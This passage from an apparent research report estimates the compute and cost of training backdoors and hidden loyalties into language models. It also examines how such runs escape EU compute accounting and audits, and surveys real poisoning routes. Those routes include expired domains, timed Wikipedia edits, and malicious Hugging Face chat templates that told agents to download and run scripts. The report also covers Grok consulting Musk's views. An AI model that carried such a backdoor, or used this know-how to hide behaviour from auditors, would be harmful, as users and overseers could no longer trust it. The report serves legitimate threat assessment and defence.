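4 × 32 billion × 122 million ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The hardware did more work than this because the team saved memory by recomputing intermediate results, which adds as much as 2 × N × D. The GPU-hours and prices in the table include this extra work and assume A100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed.

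| Tokens per conversation | Training FLOP | FLOP with recomputation | A100-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.2 × 10¹⁸ | 7.8 × 10¹⁸ | 17 | $50 |
| 1,500 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 52 | $140 |
| 3,000 | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 4.7 × 10¹⁹ | 104 | $290 |

The penalty for changing the model's ordinary answers would add some GPU time, since both the original and the trained model must process samples of everyday chat. Small fine-tuning jobs may also run well below 40 per cent of peak speed, and at 20 per cent the GPU-hours and prices would double. Training a narrow loyalty into a 32-billion-parameter model would probably still cost only hundreds of dollars.

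### Compared with a frontier training run

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a convenient reference point for the largest models. It is ten times the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The table compares each attack's compute with that of such a run, both for a single attempt and multiplied by 1,000 to allow for failed trials.

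| Case | FLOP | Share of 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,000 trials | Share of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, 8B | At most 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1 part in 45 million | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 0.002% |
| Poisoned tokens, 13B | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1 part in 3 billion | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 20% |
| Loyalty, 32B | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1 part in 6 million | 1.6 × 10²² | 0.016% |

If the frontier run used 10²⁷ FLOP, all these shares would be a tenth as large. If the loyalty conversations averaged 3,000 tokens instead of 1,500, their shares would double.

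These comparisons understate the attack's share of a full training run, because they compare an attack on a small model with the training of a much larger one, which needs more compute per token. If a frontier model used 500 billion parameters for each token, training it on the same loyalty conversations would take about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1 part in 400,000 of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A thousand trials would take 0.24 per cent of that run.

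Within any one training run, poisoned pretraining documents take up the same share of the compute as of the tokens. If a frontier model trained on 20 trillion tokens, 420,000 poisoned tokens would take about 1 part in 48 million of the compute, which is a fairer comparison than 1 part in 3 billion.

### Failed trials

Failed trials use far more compute in an attack on pretraining than in one on fine-tuning. The attacker has to pretrain a model to test each set of poisoned documents, and almost all the compute goes on clean text. A thousand trials at 13 billion parameters would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the frontier run. An attacker with less compute could test on smaller models. Training a 600-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens takes about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a thousand of those trials would take 0.04 per cent of the compute of the frontier run.

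By the same rule, the 72 models that Souly and colleagues pretrained took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in total. Showing that 250 documents were enough therefore took over 7 million times as much compute as processing those documents once in the largest model. An outsider who copies the published design doesn't need to repeat that work, but one who wants a different behaviour may need a similar amount of compute.

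Research projects give some idea of how many fine-tuning runs it takes to get a result. The whole study by Pallakonda and colleagues used at most about 420 GPU-hours, roughly 200 times as much as the 8-billion-parameter run. Nief and colleagues ran about 10,000 one-hour experiments and used around 12,000 GPU-hours, including failures. But these teams were mapping how an effect varies, and an attacker needs only one model that works. A multiplier of 1,000 is therefore probably generous for a simple backdoor, though it may not be for a behaviour that nobody has trained before.

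Published totals often leave out some of the compute a project used. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, unreported preliminary runs and comparisons used about as much compute as the original experiments reported in the paper. Muhamed and colleagues estimate 5,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours for their reported experiments, and unreported exploration roughly doubled that. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* used 109 GPU-hours in total and cost $88.60, but the main training runs took only 45 of those hours.

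At Amazon's price, a thousand training runs to implant the backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $5,500. The same number for the loyalty in the 32-billion-parameter model would cost around $140,000 if conversations averaged 1,500 tokens. Many individuals could afford the first, but the second is more realistic for a company, a state, or an insider who can use an employer's GPUs.

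Attackers can also reduce the number of poisoned examples they need by running trials to find effective ones. Muhamed and colleagues ran 200 trials on Kimi-K2.5 to find an effective pair of poisoned examples, which they mixed with 200 clean ones. Random pairs had an average success rate of 16 per cent, and the best of 200 reached 46 per cent. A search that used earlier results to choose which pairs to try next reached 72 per cent. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a search of 1,500 trials took 76 GPU-hours.

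An attacker who can place only a few samples in someone else's data may therefore be able to compensate by using more compute. This works only if the attacker can first test the attack on a similar model, with similar clean data and training settings.

### Writing the data and testing the result

Generating the training conversations can cost more than training on them. Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, according to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. If each conversation is 1,500 tokens long, the output alone for the 60,237 loyalty conversations would cost about $450, three times the estimated price of the GPU time for the 32-billion-parameter model. On the same assumptions, the 9,621 conversations that Pallakonda and colleagues generated for their backdoor would cost about $70, compared with $5.50 for a training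 run.

Shorter samples are much cheaper. For *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), researchers paid Claude Sonnet prices of about $300 for about 840,000 topic descriptions, or about 36 cents per thousand. A thousand 1,500-token conversations would cost $7.50 even from Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model.

Data generation also adds compute, since a model performs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it writes. Lamerton and Roger used DeepSeek 3.1 and Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. If Llama had written every conversation, the output would have taken:

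2 × 70 billion × 90 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is about 80 per cent of the compute for training the 32-billion-parameter model and 17 times that for training the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The average length of the conversations doesn't affect these ratios, because longer conversations increase both amounts of compute in the same proportion. An attacker can reuse the same data in several models, so the compute per model falls with each additional model.

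Testing can take more GPU time than implanting the backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 standard benchmarks to check whether the backdoored models had kept their ordinary abilities. This took about 80 GPU-hours for ten models. The average of 8 GPU-hours per model was four times as long as the 8-billion-parameter backdoor run. A single check of the backdoor took 4 to 11 minutes, so an attacker could save a lot of GPU time by running the full benchmarks only on the most promising models.

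A deliberately high estimate includes all three costs. Suppose someone made a thousand attempts at the 32-billion-parameter loyalty, wrote a new dataset each time, and spent four times as much compute on testing as on training:

1,000 × (1.6 + 1.3 + 6.4) × 10¹⁹ ≈ 9 × 10²² FLOP

This is 0.09 per cent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. For the hypothetical frontier model with 500 billion active parameters, the same allowance is about 1.2 per cent.

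### The error allowed in compute accounts

The Commission's guidelines let developers choose how to estimate training compute, as long as they judge the result to be accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. For a reported total of 10²⁶ FLOP, that tolerance is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 320 times the high estimate for the loyalty in the 32-billion-parameter model and 25 times the high estimate for the hypothetical frontier model. The only case that would use a large part of the tolerance is a thousand full rehearsals of the 13-billion-parameter pretraining run.

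The tolerance is large even for a small model. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 H100-hours to train. Thirty per cent of that is 111,000 GPU-hours, enough for 55,000 two-hour backdoor runs.

This imprecision is hard to avoid. Under the guidelines, developers may estimate compute from GPU time, which requires them to judge how close the GPUs came to their peak speed. A developer who assumes 50 per cent of peak speed when the true figure is 35 per cent overstates compute by 30 per cent of the reported total, which equals the entire tolerance.

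Much of an attacker's compute would not appear in the total even if the developer measured it perfectly. For a model that may pose systemic risk, the guidelines count compute that improves its capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even samples the developer later rejects. But they exclude evaluations and exploratory research that contributes only through what people learn from it, so most failed trials and tests would probably not count. They also exclude the recomputation that Lamerton and Roger used to save memory. For other models, the guidelines count only compute that directly updates the parameters.

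The guidelines set a separate threshold for anyone who modifies an existing model. As an indicative rule, the modifier takes on the legal duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a 32-billion-parameter model pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, the amount in one of the Commission's examples, a third of the original compute is:

6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ÷ 3 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

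The loyalty run used about one 74,000th of that. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. Reaching the lower threshold would take about 2,100 loyalty runs.

The Commission designed this rule to identify modifications large enough to change a model's general capabilities or risks significantly, not to catch hidden behaviours. The guidelines are not legally binding. The rule uses compute as a rough measure of a modification's importance. Backdoors are an exception, because a very small run can make a model dangerous in one situation and leave it unchanged in all others.

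### Poison inside a planned run

An attack may add no compute to a training run, because developers often decide in advance how many tokens a model will train on. If 250 poisoned documents enter a dataset with a fixed limit of 260 billion tokens, they displace the same amount of other text, and the 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP spent on them is part of the planned total. If the developer instead added the documents on top of the planned data, the run would be 0.00016 per cent longer.

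The same applies to an insider who slips conversations into a fine-tuning dataset. In Lamerton and Roger's most diluted run, about 48,000 of the 1.5 million exposures were to poisoned conversations. Adding the poisoned conversations to a run that a company had already planned would lengthen it by about 3 per cent, assuming all the conversations were of similar length. Replacing existing conversations with them would not lengthen it.

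The insider might still have to generate data and rehearse the attack, but could do both months earlier on other hardware. The developer's records for the final run would not include this work.

### What an auditor can learn from total compute

A total compute figure can help an auditor notice a very large undeclared run, such as the secret pretraining of a second frontier model. But if the auditor allows a 30 per cent error on a total of 10²⁶ FLOP, an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP could pass as estimation error.

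For small runs, total GPU time can be more informative. Pallakonda and colleagues made a clean and a poisoned copy of each conversation, so the poisoned model trained for 398 steps and a comparison model without poison trained for 200. If the publisher had declared only the clean data, an auditor with an accurate record of GPU time would see that the run was about twice as long as that data required. The publisher could avoid this by declaring a larger clean dataset or by replacing some clean conversations with poisoned ones.

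Itemised records that list each job's owner, starting time and input files are more useful than an annual total, because a two-hour job is invisible in the total but has its own entry in the list. Its running time would not look suspicious, however. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, the adapters with hidden behaviours and the controls used the same settings and hardware, and both took 80 to 150 minutes. At an organisation that runs thousands of short experiments, as Nief and colleagues did for a single paper, an auditor would have to examine the data or the resulting model to tell which job implanted a backdoor.

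## Evidence from deployed models and public data sources

Attackers don't report how many samples and GPU-hours they used, as laboratory researchers can, so the evidence from outside the laboratory is indirect. Some of it concerns how easily an outsider could get material into public training sets. The rest comes from malicious uploads to model-sharing sites and from commercial chatbots that behaved oddly.

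### Buying expired domains

The best-known price comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which showed that $60 would have bought a year's control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a list of about 408 million web links to captioned images. Anyone training on these images has to download them from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names had expired, and whoever bought one could put a different image at the old address.

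At July 2023 domain prices, $60 bought control of about 41,000 images. The buyer could affect only people who downloaded the images after the purchase, so the researchers checked whether anyone still did. They bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged requests for six months. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in that time, but they served only error messages.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" tested poisoning on a private copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the data, changed how the trained model classified a chosen image in 60 per cent of attempts. That model matches images to captions and doesn't write text, so the result doesn't show how many samples a language-model backdoor would need.

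The $60 figure also excludes labour. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, objected in Fast Company Middle East that finding the expired links, buying the domains and preparing the material would probably be more trouble than the attack was worth.

The price is now out of date. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, began publishing a hash for each image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. However, three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

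Checking hashes also discards a lot of harmless data, because websites often resize or re-encode images. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

Researchers' estimates of how much poisoned data an attacker needs have also fallen. Carlini and colleagues treated 0.01 per cent of a dataset as enough for known attacks. In the largest pretraining run by Souly and colleagues, that share would have been 26 million tokens, about 60 times as many as in the 250 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish.

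### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which many language-model datasets include. Developers usually train on official snapshots, not on the live site. Wikipedia made snapshots of its English edition twice a month, copying the articles in a predictable order over nearly a day. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before an article is copied stays in the snapshot permanently.

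The researchers made no edits. They used past records to predict when each article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour, and to measure how long editors took to undo changes. From this they estimated that at least 6.5 per cent of well-timed malicious edits would get into an English snapshot. For the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2.

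At the English rate, the number of edits needed to get 250 into one snapshot would be:

250 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 3,800

Anyone making that many malicious edits in about a day would almost certainly hit Wikipedia's edit limits and bans, which the estimate ignores. Repeated attempts on a few chosen articles might work better. The estimate therefore shows that the snapshot procedure had a weakness, but not what a successful attack would require.

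The researchers proposed copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until moderators had reviewed recent changes. They calculated that copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5 per cent of them. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

### From a web page to a training run

Buying a domain on an existing list gives an attacker an unusually direct way to alter the training data. LAION's makers filtered the links using the original images, so a replacement image would bypass that filter. A developer might still filter the images again after downloading them.

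A new page on the open web has further to go. A crawler has to find it, and the software that extracts the text has to keep the relevant passage. The page then has to get past filters that remove duplicates and low-quality text, and the developer may train on only a sample of what remains. Suppose a crawler collected half of an attacker's pages, the filters kept a fifth of those, and the developer sampled half of the rest:

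0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05

If 5% of an attacker's pages were included in training, the attacker would have to publish 5,000 pages to get 250 in. The 5% is an invented figure, because developers rarely publish the real one for commercial models. An average could also be misleading, since similar pages tend to be included or excluded together. Souly and colleagues wrote all their poisoned documents to one pattern, and a filter that recognised the pattern might remove nearly all of them.

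A general web crawl is also hard to defend. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, has no trusted original to compare a page with, and that legitimate pages change all the time.

### Models and adapters on public hubs

Publishing a finished model avoids this filtering. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosted about 3.27 million public model repositories in late November 2026. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, such sites offer hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, and people often merge one into a model and deploy the result after only a quick check.

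People also commonly change a model's behaviour and republish it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the site had more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. These are not backdoors, because the labels disclose the change.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model's code or files from behaviour trained into its weights. Ordinary security software can often find malware, but a trained backdoor is harder to find because it is only a pattern in billions of numbers. The malicious model uploads that investigators confirmed in 2026 contained malware, not trained backdoors.

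In the largest search, the security researcher Düzgün scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face and found five malicious language models from two uploaders, downloaded 2,428 times in total (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). Dobler (2026) reported in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* that Hugging Face then blocked all five.

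Some of these models behaved as if they had a trained backdoor because the uploader had edited the chat template, a small program in the model file that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a hidden instruction telling the model to download and run a script if it was working as an agent. The uploader needed no poisoned samples or GPU time.

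The other uploader hid a remote-access program inside the model files and changed the templates days later, so a check of the templates on the day of upload would have found nothing wrong. Düzgün's tool inspects templates and surplus data without running the model. It could not have found a backdoor in the weights, so the total of five cannot be used to estimate how many models have such a backdoor.

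Other uploads were malware presented as models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found a supposed Llama model, published by an AI agent, whose files were a program for stealing passwords and keys. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims. Ali's *Malicious ML Model Report* (May 2026) described files named as LoRA weights that ran hostile code when a user loaded them.

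There appears to be no confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of someone maliciously publishing a language model with a backdoor trained into its weights. Lists of real attacks sometimes include demonstrations. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article by the security company AISLE, says that such attacks have "already happened in the wild". Its example is PoisonGPT, a model altered to output a false claim and uploaded to a public hub as a demonstration.

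### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

The best-known case of a deployed model deferring to one person is Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering political questions. In *Grok* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and requested a one-word answer. Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

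The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes Grok running similar searches when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked about mangoes. The behaviour was not consistent. Willison mentions another user whose Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides.

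Willison found no mention of Musk in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. His best guess was that Grok had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so looked to Musk's views when asked for its own. xAI gave a similar explanation and treated the behaviour as unintended, writing that it was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". It promised to fix the model and changed the prompt to tell Grok not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs.

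Outside experts disagreed about the cause. In The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, a software architect says the behaviour "seems baked into the core of Grok", while the computer scientist Talia Ringer thinks Grok probably took the question as asking for xAI's or Musk's views.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites the episode as a reason to study such loyalties. The episode shows that a deployed model can treat one person's views as special without being instructed to. But users could see the searches in Grok's displayed reasoning, and there is no public evidence that anyone trained the behaviour in deliberately. The episode also doesn't show how much data or compute it takes to implant a loyalty, because nobody implanted one if xAI's explanation is right, and nobody outside the company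 knows how much was used if it is wrong.

An earlier incident with Grok had a clearer cause. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that an employee had added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The line favoured two named people and required no training. xAI removed it after users pointed it out.

### Why public cases say little about cost

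Suspicious behaviour in a commercial model rarely has a clear explanation. Tests in April 2025 found that Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* suggests that further fine-tuning might be responsible, but outsiders could not check this.

Web searches can also produce a political lean. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study in which Grok recommended the Republican in 92 per cent of nearly 500 election races. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, so much of the lean may have come from the sources it found. The researchers also noticed extra hidden instructions in some requests, which could have contributed.

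The opposite error is to overlook a hidden behaviour that is really there. Even a user who meets the payload of a backdoor may take it for an ordinary mistake. Suppose 100 models on a hub had trained backdoors and each had a 1 per cent chance of exposure. The chance that none had come to light would be:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

Better scanners would raise the chance of exposure, but they can still miss backdoors and narrow loyalties. Microsoft's scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, which often include the poisoned samples, and then looks for phrases that act like triggers. Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, using backdoors its own researchers had implanted. The scanner needs access to the weights. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so a narrow loyalty would be harder to find.

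Poisoned data is easier to find when investigators have a clean original for comparison. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack. They had the original images for one dataset, where the only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. For LAION-400M they had only numerical summaries of the original images. About 175 million images had changed, so the team examined a sample of a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. These results are reasonable evidence that the attack was not widespread in those datasets in 2022. No one has published a comparable search of the weights on model hubs.

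If trained backdoors are rare on public hubs, the reason may be that attackers have easier methods, rather than that training a backdoor takes a lot of compute or data. The uploader who edited a chat template got a trigger and a payload without training anything. Attackers who can do that have little reason to train a backdoor, even if training takes little compute and data, unless they need one that survives an inspection of the files.
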